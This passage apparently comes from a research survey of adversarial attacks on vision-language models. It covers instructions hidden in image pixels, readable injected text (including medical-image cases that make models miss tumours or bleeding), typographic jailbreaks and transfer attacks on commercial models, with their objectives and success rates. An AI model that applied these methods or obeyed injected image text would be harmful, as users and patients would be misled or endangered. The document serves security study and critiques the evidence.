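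Most of the evidence comes from MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, 2023 models with limited safety training, and DGSIP still included all three in its 2026 tests. JailBound tested Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, which are newer but still older than Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. Stronger safety training could make both the image and the text suffix fail, or it could make combining them more useful. The Qwen2.5-VL results hint at the second possibility, but one model and a phrase-matching judge aren't enough to establish it.

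## Experiments with instructions carried by the image

An image can carry an instruction in hidden or readable form. The hidden form is an output-space attack, in which pixel changes make the model behave as if someone had instructed it. In the readable form, the image contains text that the model reads and follows.

In 2023, researchers got open models to follow instructions hidden in an image, though these models did not follow instructions written in the image as visible text. By 2025, larger models were following written instructions without any optimisation.

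### A forced first answer

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, wanted an image that an innocent user would show to a chatbot and that would then steer the rest of the conversation. They began with two simpler ideas, and both failed. Writing the instruction on the picture had no effect on LLaVA or PandaGPT, another open model. They also considered matching the image's features to the language model's vectors for the words of the instruction. But the image encoder and the word vectors come from separately trained networks, and no image produces features close enough to the words. PandaGPT also compresses the whole image into a vector the size of a single text token, which leaves little room for a sentence. Even a perfect match would have replaced the picture's content, so the chatbot could not have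 discussed the picture with the user.

Their working method has two stages. The attacker first optimises the image so that the model gives a chosen first answer w, using the cross-entropy loss with teacher forcing. This answer contains the instruction, phrased as the model's own promise to follow it. The second stage needs no further optimisation, because a chatbot rereads the whole conversation before each reply:

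second answer = model(first question, image, w, second question)

The instruction is now in the conversation as ordinary text, and the model tends to act on it for as long as it stays there, so the pixels have to control only one answer.

In the published examples, LLaVA talked like a pirate or like Harry Potter, or kept mentioning cows, and it could still describe the picture. These examples are proofs of concept without success rates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on the pixel changes, and the user always began by asking for a description of the image. The user sees the instruction in the first answer, which might reveal the attack.

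### Images that bias the answer

A later method from the same laboratory removes the visible promise. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (earlier titled *Soft Prompts Go Hard*), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted the model to answer questions about a picture sensibly but with a slant the attacker chose. For example, a share-price chart could make the model give an optimistic reading whatever the user asked.

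For each picture, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions and then answer each one with the desired slant. They used 40 of these pairs to optimise the image and kept 60 for testing. The attack minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | x + δ, qᵢ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where aᵢ is the slanted answer to question qᵢ. This is universal training with a different target for each question. Every target answers its question, so the optimisation has a reason to keep the picture's content intact. The slant is the one thing that all the targets share.

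The tests used 15 pictures, three open models and 12 objectives, with pixel changes of up to 32/255. For comparison, the researchers also typed the instruction next to a clean image, which a real attacker could not do. Each cell below gives, in order, the share of answers that met the objective with no attack, with the typed instruction and with the altered image.

| Objective | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
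|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44% | 13 / 68 / 41% | 11 / 36 / 43% |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33% | 3 / 25 / 5% | 26 / 2 / 18% |
| Answer in Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80% | 0 / 1 / 21% | 0 / 1 / 37% |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45% | 0 / 27 / 18% | 0 / 13 / 27% |
| Advertise an investment | 0 / 36 / 51% | 0 / 9 / 33% | 0 / 1 / 49% |
| Include a malicious link | 0 / 11 / 22% | 0 / 9 / 25% | 0 / 1 / 31% |

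Across all 12 objectives and three models, the image did at least as well as the typed instruction in 27 of 36 cases. The typed instructions were easy to match, because these models followed them badly. InstructBLIP gave formal answers 94% of the time without any instruction, but only 13% of the time when told to answer formally. Some objectives also required almost no change, since all the models already answered in English. When the objective was a negative tone, the image attack had almost no effect on LLaVA and made InstructBLIP less negative than usual.

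The results for Spanish, advertising and links are stronger evidence, because the models never did these things unprompted. LLaVA almost never switched to Spanish on request but did so for 21% of questions about the altered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that training LLaVA to describe images suppressed abilities that its language model still had, and that the pixel changes can trigger them. Bailey and colleagues trained each false-fact image to reproduce the model's response to a typed statement, so those images could not have triggered suppressed abilities.

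ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture, compared with none for images made with Qi and colleagues' jailbreak method. The image features changed more than these results suggest. On two of the three models, the average similarity between an altered picture's features and the original's was closer to the similarity between two unrelated pictures than to the similarity after an ordinary edit such as blurring or flipping.

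The effect is also fragile. At 16/255, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for clean images. Saving the altered picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, cut it to 23%. In a transfer test, images optimised on MiniGPT-4 made LLaVA's answers positive 47% of the time, more than the 41% for images optimised on LLaVA itself. The researchers had picked the most successful of ten saved versions for this test, which may explain the higher figure. On GPT-4o, even the chosen version produced fewer positive answers than a clean image.

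### Disturbing an answer and delivering a message

*VisInject* separates two outcomes that a single success rate can combine, changing the model's answer and delivering the attacker's message. The experiment placed each of seven target phrases, including a web address, a request for a card number and a political claim, in seven pictures. Four small open models answered 15 harmless questions about every picture. With three sets of surrogate models, this gave 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to the altered version.

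The attack changed 66.4% of the answers. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the target, and two (0.030%) contained the target word for word.

The first figure comes from a sensitive measure, which counts an answer as changed if a text-matching program finds it less than 85% similar to the answer for the clean picture. Harmless rewording can therefore count as a change. A language model used as a judge found substantial changes in 46.6% of the pairs. The overall average also combines BLIP-2, whose answers did not change at all in 2,205 pairs, with three other models whose answers changed almost every time.

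*VisInject* suggests that BLIP-2's Q-Former may filter out the noise. But VT-Attack and IPGA both succeeded against BLIP-2 with half the pixel budget, so having a Q-Former does not make a model immune in general. *VisInject*'s other explanations, such as the image being shrunk before it reaches BLIP-2, are more plausible. A fault in the test setup is also possible, because identical wording in every pair is unusual.

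The low delivery rate probably comes more from how *VisInject* builds its images than from hidden instructions in general. The method first uses Rahmatullaev and colleagues' universal training to make one abstract image that pushes the surrogate models towards the target phrase. Because that image looks nothing like a photograph, a pretrained network called AnyAttack converts it into noise of at most 16/255, which the attacker adds to an ordinary picture.

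The phrase can easily get lost in this conversion. AnyAttack first uses CLIP to reduce the abstract image to 768 numbers, which mainly describe what a picture shows. The abstract image works through an exact pattern of pixels, which these numbers may not preserve. AnyAttack then generates new noise from the numbers without checking whether a model still produces the phrase, and the attacker never optimises the final picture for the target. Some traces of meaning survived. After an attack whose target mentioned a card number, a model described a shipping bill with invented account numbers.

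Bailey and colleagues optimised the final image directly and got their fixed sentence 94% of the time with a quarter of the budget. *VisInject* is therefore only weak evidence that delivery is hard, though it is good evidence that a high rate of changed answers is a poor measure of delivery. Testing the abstract images without the conversion would show how much is lost at each stage, but *VisInject* leaves this to future work.

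*VisInject* also reports that the few successes cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or account number would fit. This is true of the clearest cases, including the word-for-word example the paper describes in detail, a web address in a screenshot of code. The pattern doesn't hold across all 50 hits, since the four screenshots and documents average 7.25 hits each and the three photographs average 7.

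The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper describes checking it against a "human labeller", but that labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, another language model. The two agreed well on whether an answer contained the target (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which doesn't show that people would agree with either. This uncertainty matters little for exact matches and more for the 31 weakest hits, such as a picture of a cat that a model described as a collage containing the word "PRESIDENT".

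### Readable text, from labels to requests

The earliest attacks that used readable text in images relied on labels. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that single units inside CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name or symbol. One unit responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, called these typographic attacks and warned that they were more than an academic concern. In the best-known example, which The Decoder describes, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

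A VLM can mistake a written label for the object it's attached to, as a classifier can, but it can also treat text in an image as a request. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) turned harmful requests into pictures of text and submitted them to six open models, which complied 82.5% of the time on average. The result was consistent with the view that safety training on text didn't fully extend to images.

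The user in *FigStep* is the attacker, so the attack is a jailbreak and not prompt injection.

### Reading the text and obeying it

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested separately whether models could read text in an image and whether they would obey it. He put two instructions on a picture of a tiger and asked each model what the picture showed. The easier instruction was to give a greeting instead of a description, and the harder one was to pretend that the tiger was a cat. He also asked each model what text it could see.

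Every model could read the text, but PaliGemma, MiniGPT and the smaller Qwen-VL and LLaVA models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, ignored both instructions. LLaVA with 72 billion parameters and the commercial Qwen-VL-Max followed the easier one, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed both. Zhu attributes this to larger models being better at following instructions. The test is informal, since it used one subject and two instructions, and the models differ in training as well as size. It does show that a model can read an instruction in an image without following it.

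His main experiment placed readable text in images under a pixel budget. The program found areas of nearly uniform colour, such as a plain wall, and shifted the pixels under each letter by ε. This made the text faint to a person but kept its outlines clean. The model had to choose the breed of the cat or dog in each of 500 photographs from four options, and the hidden text told it to name a particular wrong breed. LLaVA-Next-72B got 91.0% right without an attack.

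| Budget | Faint text, chosen wrong breed | Best transferred pixel attack, chosen wrong breed |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 12.6% |

If the model's ordinary errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, it would name the chosen breed about 3% of the time with no attack, so the pixel attacks gained only a few percentage points. Zhu built them on a 7-billion-parameter model because computing gradients through the 72-billion-parameter model took too much computation. The comparison therefore shows that text beats a transferred attack, but not how text would compare with an attack optimised on the target. The text results are also the best of five font sizes and up to three repetition counts, which slightly overstates how well text works. Even so, an attacker who could not run the target model obtained a chosen answer in more than a third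 of cases at 8/255, with almost no computation.

### Instructions in medical images

The effect also occurs with medical images, where a wrong answer could do serious harm. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, tissue slides and photographs of melanomas. They asked four commercial models to describe each image. An injected instruction told the model to describe the organ but say that it looked healthy.

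| Model | Missed lesions, no injection | Missed lesions, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The study made 594 attacks. Its attack success rate, which ranges from 33% to 67%, is the rate of missed tumours with an attack minus the rate without one. This correction is sensible because an attack on a model that already misses a third of tumours would otherwise look effective even if it did nothing. But the figures combine three methods, one of which put the instruction in the typed request instead of an image. Putting it in the image under examination was about as harmful as typing it, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Putting it in a preceding image was less harmful overall.

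Tiny or low-contrast lettering worked about as well as large black text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low-contrast text worked less well on the two Claude models, perhaps because they could not read it. For Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate fell from 69% with high-contrast text to 14% with low-contrast text. The latter is below its 35% rate without any injection, which shows that comparisons between such small groups are uncertain.

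### Font size and embedding distance

If a model has to read the text in an image, an attack's success should depend on how legible the text is. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, a Cisco study, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested this with 1,000 harmful prompts. They rendered each prompt in black on a white 1024 × 1024 pixel image at 12 font sizes, and typed a neutral request to follow the instructions in the image. Because that request tells the model to obey the image, the experiment measures jailbreaks, although Cisco calls them prompt injection.

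| How the model received the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6-pixel font | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8-pixel font | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10-pixel font | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 20-pixel font | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Success rises steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levels off. GPT-4o and Claude complied much less often with a picture of a prompt than with the same prompt typed out, the opposite of what *FigStep* would suggest. The other two models showed a smaller gap or none. The vendors' external filters were off, so the rates apply to the models, not the finished products. The judge, GPT-4o, counted any useful information as a success, even if it came with warnings.

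GPT-4o may have complied less often with prompts shown as images partly because GCG suffixes stop working in that form. Of the 1,000 prompts, 229 contained GCG suffixes. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of these as text and 4.9% as images, a difference that accounts for more than half of the overall gap between its text and image compliance. GCG optimizes an exact sequence of text tokens, but a model shown a picture of the suffix receives visual tokens instead. Mistral and Qwen still complied with more than 70% of the GCG prompts as images, perhaps because a weaker attack is enough to make them comply.

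Balakrishnan and colleagues then asked whether a simple measurement could predict success. An embedding model turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where a picture and its description should lie close together. With u for the image's vector and v for the vector of the text it contains, they computed

d = ‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖

Both vectors have length 1 after the division, so d² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), and a smaller distance means a higher cosine similarity. With the embedding model JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at a font size of 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, so the similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. Across the 12 font sizes, the correlation between distance and success was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the target and which of two embedding models they used. They conclude that embedding distance reliably predicts success.

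The data suggest, more narrowly, that JinaCLIP distance indicates whether a model can read the text but gives little information about whether it will comply. Most of the correlation between distance and attack success comes from the 6- and 8-pixel fonts, which the models read poorly. From 10 to 28 pixels, distance keeps falling while success stays flat. For Claude, the correlation over those ten sizes is about +0.8, the opposite sign, largely because the 10-pixel font happened to do best.

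Heavily blurring the text cut Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%. Rotating it by 30 degrees halved Mistral's rate and left GPT-4o's unchanged. The paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but Claude's rate also fell by about half, from 18.0% to 8.3%.

### Small changes that make degraded text work

A correlation doesn't show that reducing the distance would make an attack succeed. Two of the Cisco researchers tested this directly. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, took pictures of harmful prompts that were tiny, rotated or blurred, and altered the pixels to bring each picture closer to its own text in four embedding models:

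maximise (1/4) Σ cos(imageₖ(x + δ), textₖ(prompt)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 32/255

imageₖ and textₖ are the image and text encoders of embedding model k. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not match an image to text when the two networks had been trained separately, but developers train these embedding models to place images and texts in one space. The attack combines both forms of instruction, with readable words in the picture and optimised noise that helps the model recognise them. It doesn't require access to the target model.

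The experiment used 50 prompts for each kind of degradation. Every prompt was chosen because it had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as typed text and failed on both as a degraded picture, which is why the starting success rates are 0%.

| Degradation | GPT-4o after the change | Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel font | 2% | 2% |
| 8-pixel font | 10% | 8% |
| Rotated 90° | 16% | 22% |
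| Blur, noise and low contrast | 8% | 14% |
| Heavy blur | 10% | 28% |

Sorting the failures showed that the change restored legibility and reduced refusals. With heavily blurred text, Claude returned an empty answer to 39 of the 50 prompts before the change and to 14 afterwards. With rotated text, its refusals fell from 27 to 19, but some of its empty answers also disappeared, so the two effects are hard to separate.

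Some prompts selected because they had failed would probably succeed later by chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt. The experiment did not retest the unchanged pictures or test random noise, so chance could explain much of the 8–10% results. Chance is unlikely to explain Claude's 28% on heavily blurred text, because only 0.7% of the full set of 1,000 prompts had succeeded under that blur. Mistral already complied with most of the degraded prompts and often complied less after the change. For example, its rate fell from 86% to 74% on pictures with blur, noise and low contrast.

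The budget of 32/255 is large for a pixel attack, and each picture took about two and a half hours to optimise. An attacker who controls the whole picture could write the text more clearly instead, so the method is more relevant to someone who has to keep the text hard for people to read.

### Why better models can be easier to instruct

A readable instruction has to pass two stages, which gives a simple way to think about progress:

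P(success) = P(model reads the text) × P(model acts on it, having read it)

Better vision raises the first factor, and Zhu's comparison suggests that better instruction-following can raise the second. A developer can't simply train a model to ignore all text in images, because users photograph homework questions for it to answer, or ask it to complete a form by following the printed directions. The model has to work out which text the user wants it to obey, and the pixels don't record who wrote it. Ordinary safeguards may not help. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) points out that deployed defences against prompt injection, such as instruction detectors and perplexity filters, examine the text of a request but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

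Training can make a model less likely to follow text in an image even as its vision improves. In Balakrishnan and Mendapara's tests of GPT-4o with a 6-pixel font, failures to read the text fell from 35 to 10 of the 50 prompts after they altered the pictures, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. This protection depends on the text being recognisably harmful. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no obvious reason to refuse text that gives a false dog breed or claims that an organ looks healthy.

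The best evidence of improvement on that kind of text comes from a study of surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 short clips with tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. They then added misleading text to the picture, such as a statement that there was no bleeding.

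| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, misleading text throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 16% |

The newer Gemini model kept about 62% of its original accuracy, compared with 30% for its predecessor, but half of its answers were still wrong. It sometimes warned that the overlaid text didn't match the video. Something in its development evidently helped, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the cause was training against injection, better vision or stronger reasoning. Brief attacks at the start or end of a clip did less damage, leaving its accuracy at 71% and 73%.

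A smaller test on ten clips with visible bleeding disguised the false statement as device information or as small red text. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the bleeding 93% of the time with the device-style text and 87% with the small red text, compared with 77% with the more conspicuous overlay. GPT-o4-mini-high recognised it 50% of the time with both the device-style text and the overlay.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably protect them. It raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The models also made mistakes about the colour and flow of the blood before reaching a verdict. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts perception rather than only overriding the final decision. But a model that has already accepted the false statement could write reasoning to fit it, so the written steps are not conclusive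 evidence of disrupted perception.

Clusmann and colleagues also found that a typed reminder to behave ethically cut successful injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but had no significant effect on the other three models. Both medical studies suggest that a model's training affects how readily it follows text in an image. None of these experiments tested a model newer than 2025, and the newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral-Large-3, appear only in the jailbreak tests. It remains unclear whether the models of 2026 are better at ignoring a plausible, harmless-looking instruction that the user didn't write.

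## Transfer tests on models the attacker cannot open

Images that make a model describe something that isn't there have transferred from open surrogate models to several commercial ones, but images that make a model comply with harmful requests have mostly failed to transfer, even between open models.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attack that fools one image classifier may not fool others. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 images to fool the classifier ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, then tested them on seven other classifiers. Ten small gradient steps made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.6% of the images, but the other classifiers misclassified only 7.5% to 36.5%. A single large step fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, yet it beat the ten-step attack on all seven others. The extra steps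 had fitted the noise to peculiarities of ResNet-50.

Transfer methods try to prevent this. One remedy is momentum, which replaces the gradient at each step with a running total:

g ← μ · g + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁

Here μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. A direction that helps at every step builds up, while one that helps only briefly tends to cancel out. Momentum raised the range on the other seven classifiers to 14.5–57.9%. Variance tuning, which also corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby images, raised it to 31.9–70.8%. These attacks only had to cause some error, which is easier than making an unseen model give a chosen answer.

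### Crops, ensembles and local features

Most transfer attacks on VLMs are representation-space attacks that use public CLIP encoders as surrogates. AttackVLM, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues published in 2023, established this approach. It changes an image until its summary vector matches that of a target sentence or a target picture. Matching a picture worked better, and most later methods also match pictures.

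M-Attack, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, adds random cropping. At each step it cuts out a random region covering 50% to 100% of the altered image, enlarges the region to full size and compares its features with the target's. With c for the crop, fₖ for surrogate encoder k and t for the target picture, it solves

maximise average over c and k of cos(fₖ(c(x + δ)), fₖ(t)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

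This objective penalizes noise that works only when every pixel is in its exact place. The crops overlap most in the middle of the picture, so details of the target accumulate there. Matching the whole image to the whole target instead gave Li and colleagues the highest feature similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models. As with ResNet-50, the best result on the surrogate predicted transfer poorly.

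M-Attack also averages over an ensemble, a set of surrogates that the attacker optimises against at the same time. Its three CLIP encoders differ in patch size and training data. Encoders with small patches push the noise towards fine detail, while those with large patches push it towards overall structure.

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FOA-Attack, which matches local features as well as the summary vector. The method groups each image's patch features into a few clusters, then looks for the pairing between the altered image's clusters and the target's that gives the smallest total distance, a problem known as optimal transport. The distance between two clusters is one minus their cosine similarity.

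Suppose the clusters have the same values as the tokens in the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) for the dog and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the cat. Pairing them in order gives a cosine distance of 0.4 for each pair, and swapping the pairs reduces it to 0.2. The attack would therefore mostly use the swapped pairing, with a little of the other blended in to make the calculation faster. Because the pairing ignores position, it should depend less on how a particular encoder divides the image into patches.

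FOA-Attack also gives more weight to surrogates on which the loss is falling slowly, so that the easiest one doesn't dominate. In tests on 1,000 images, Jia and colleagues report better transfer than earlier methods to both open and closed models. However, the method starts with three clusters and moves to five if the attack fails. If failure is judged by the target model's answer, some images get a second attempt, which would favour FOA-Attack over a method that gets only one.

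*SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of overfitting. An attack that targets a single picture of a cat might copy the pose and background along with the cat. SGHA-Attack therefore uses an image generator to make many pictures from the target sentence and keeps the five that best match the sentence. It then aligns the altered image with a weighted mixture of the five, at several layers of the encoder and at its output.

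All these methods optimise each image separately. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a network on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, to turn the features of any target picture into noise in a single pass. The researchers added the noise to unrelated pictures and trained the network to make the surrogate's features for the result closer to the target's than to those of other pictures. Each new attack then takes very little compute, but the noise conveys a picture's content rather than a chosen sentence, which is one reason *VisInject* rarely delivered its messages.

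### Why transfer should work

If the target model uses the same frozen encoder as the surrogate, the noise produces identical features in both, and only the connector and language model differ. Much of the effect may remain even after fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues point out that VLMs inherit weaknesses from their encoders' original training, so noise designed for an ordinary image classifier can sometimes mislead a VLM too.

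Commercial vendors rarely disclose their encoders, but a vendor that trains its own will probably use a large set of captioned web images, as CLIP's developers did. Two encoders trained on similar images to make the same distinctions may rely on similar visual cues. Li and colleagues base their ensemble on this idea. If it is right, noise that carries features common to several public encoders should also affect a private one.

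### Misdescribed images on commercial models

AttackVLM's images had almost no effect on two commercial models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Zhang, Ye and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, using 100 target images, and asked each model whether a description of the target was highly, partially or not relevant to the altered picture. AttackVLM succeeded on 0% of the images with Gemini and at most 2% with GPT-4o mini. AnyAttack succeeded on 31% with Gemini and 38% with GPT-4o mini.

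These figures generously count "partially relevant" as a success. But AttackVLM's near-zero results suggest that the models rarely labeled an unrelated description relevant, so chance is unlikely to explain AnyAttack's lead. The comparison is weaker evidence for the value of the noise generator, because the version of AnyAttack in this test had also trained against two auxiliary models. On an open-model classification task, adding those models raised its success rate from 17.5% to 44.8%. An older classifier attack that the researchers adapted reached 24.8% on the same task and up to 28% on GPT-4o mini. Much of AnyAttack's advantage may therefore come from using several surrogates.

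Li and colleagues report success rates above 90% for M-Attack on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Their main test used 100 images, and they scored the answers with keyword matching and a GPT judge. Wang, Luo and colleagues later tested M-Attack alongside their own method on 100 pairs of images and target sentences, with three CLIP encoders as surrogates and GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell in the table gives the share of images that the model misdescribed, followed by the share that it described as the attacker wanted.

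| Budget and attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, AttackVLM | 8% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 12% / 0% |
| 8/255, M-Attack | 32% / 4% | 25% / 3% | 19% / 1% |
| 8/255, SGHA-Attack | 61% / 20% | 37% / 8% | 25% / 3% |
| 16/255, AttackVLM | 14% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 19% / 0% |
| 16/255, M-Attack | 87% / 47% | 79% / 45% | 52% / 7% |
| 16/255, SGHA-Attack | 97% / 79% | 89% / 67% | 67% / 26% |

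M-Attack's 47% on GPT-4o is about half the rate in its original paper. The 87% rate when any wrong description counts as a success is much closer to the original figure, so the success criterion probably explains part of the gap, though the images and targets also differed. With 100 pairs, the standard error of each rate is at most five points. SGHA-Attack's lead on GPT-4o is well beyond chance at either budget, but the differences on Claude 3.5 at 8/255 are not.

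The larger budget matters a great deal, although the test also raised the number of optimisation steps from 100 to 300. The white-box attack TokRA replaced the content of more than a third of its images at 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 budget used here. The larger budget can also make the changes noticeable. Structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.89 at 8/255 to 0.75 at 16/255. In one example, Claude 3.5 reported a cat near a window, as the attacker wanted, but called the picture a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering", which might lead a user to suspect tampering.

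Another method gave similar results at 8/255. Cao and colleagues' Q-Former attacks got GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to give the attacker's chosen answer on 8% to 17% of images.

The ranking of methods on open models can differ from their ranking on closed ones. At 8/255, AttackVLM's picture-matching version got the attacker's description from BLIP-2 82.8% of the time and M-Attack only 9.9%, but on GPT-4o the order was reversed. The settings that Wang, Luo and colleagues list for larger surrogates correspond to the encoders in their open targets, so the open tests were probably grey-box, meaning the attacker had the target's encoder. If so, M-Attack's random crops would have wasted effort, because the attacker could fit the noise to that encoder exactly. The surrogates also differed between the two tests, so cropping may not fully explain the reversal.

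### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to produce images that would jailbreak models they hadn't used in the optimisation. They worked with more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built themselves. Most came from the Prismatic family, whose members combine different encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could check whether sharing a particular component made transfer more likely.

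The researchers used output-space attacks, adjusting an image for up to 50,000 steps to raise the probability of harmful answers to a set of training requests, with no limit on the pixel changes. Claude 3 Opus then rated the answers to new requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (both harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100%.

Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, within about 500 steps. Safety training of the language model didn't slow the attack. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with the original.

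Optimising an image against several models at once did not help it transfer to other models. The researchers optimised a separate image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

They then looked for easier cases by starting with a model assembled and trained in a single stage and varying one detail at a time.

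| How the target differed from the attacked model | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, against 87.5% on the attacked model |
| Training for three epochs (passes through the data) instead of one | Score of about 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
| Connector trained alone before joint training | No transfer |

Finally, they trained an image against eight of these closely related models together and tested it on the ninth. The image transferred almost perfectly, except when the ninth was the model with the separately trained connector. An attacker could therefore succeed with enough near-copies of the target, such as earlier checkpoints or variants that a developer has released. An attacker targeting a closed model with no open relatives would have nothing comparable to train on.

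Schaeffer and colleagues offer two explanations. The connector result suggests that how a model passes image features to its language model matters, because both versions started with the same encoder and language model. Images may also give the optimiser too much freedom, since there are vastly more possible images than GCG suffixes. The optimiser may find an image that exploits a separate quirk in each of the eight models rather than a weakness they share with a ninth.

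The researchers stress that transferable jailbreaks may still be possible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. But Rahmatullaev and colleagues later trained universal images on three models, and these also had almost no effect on most other models.

Some studies report successful transfer. In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported that images optimised on versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke several other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues question this result because the study counted any answer that didn't begin with a refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could pass. It also gave no success rates for unaltered images. When they gave LLaVA a prompt from the study's example of strong transfer to that model, but without an image, it produced nearly the same harmful answer. The study's success rate of about 25% on LLaVA is also close to the rate Schaeffer and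 colleagues measured on their own models without an attack.

### The goal or the method?

The simplest explanation for these results is that attacks that make a model misdescribe an image transfer better than attacks that make it break its rules. Pixel limits can't explain the difference, since the jailbreak images failed with no limit while the misdescribed images succeeded at 16/255. Lenient judging explains part of the difference. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 87% if any wrong description counts, but 47% if the model must give the description the attacker chose. Yet SGHA-Attack reached 79% by the stricter measure on a closed model, while the jailbreak attacks failed on open ones.

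A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the two groups of studies used different methods. The successful attacks on perception match encoder features, whereas the failed jailbreaks optimise the output text through a complete VLM. Studies that combine goals and methods differently help to separate the effect of the goal from that of the method.

| Goal | Optimises | Result on models outside the optimisation |
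|---|---|---|
| Describe different content (SGHA-Attack) | Encoder features | 26–79% on three closed models at 16/255 |
| Produce an attacker's chosen behaviour other than a jailbreak (Bailey and colleagues) | Output text | None on a third model after training on two |
| Comply with harmful requests (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Output text | Little or none, except on closely related models |
| Comply with a harmful request written in degraded text (Balakrishnan and Mendapara) | Features of image and text | 2–28% on two closed models at 32/255 |

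An attack's method seems to predict transfer at least as well as its goal does. Bailey and colleagues' attack failed to transfer even though it wasn't meant to jailbreak the model. Balakrishnan and Mendapara's jailbreak had some success, but this is modest support because chance and the readable text both probably contributed.

A plausible explanation is that developers train connectors on ordinary pictures, so any working connector has to translate the features of a cat into something its language model treats as a cat. An attacker who reproduces those features can rely on every working connector to translate them correctly. An output-space attacker can use features that no ordinary picture produces, and nothing in that training makes different connectors treat such features alike. That would explain why sharing an encoder didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues, and why training the connector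 separately was enough to block their attack.

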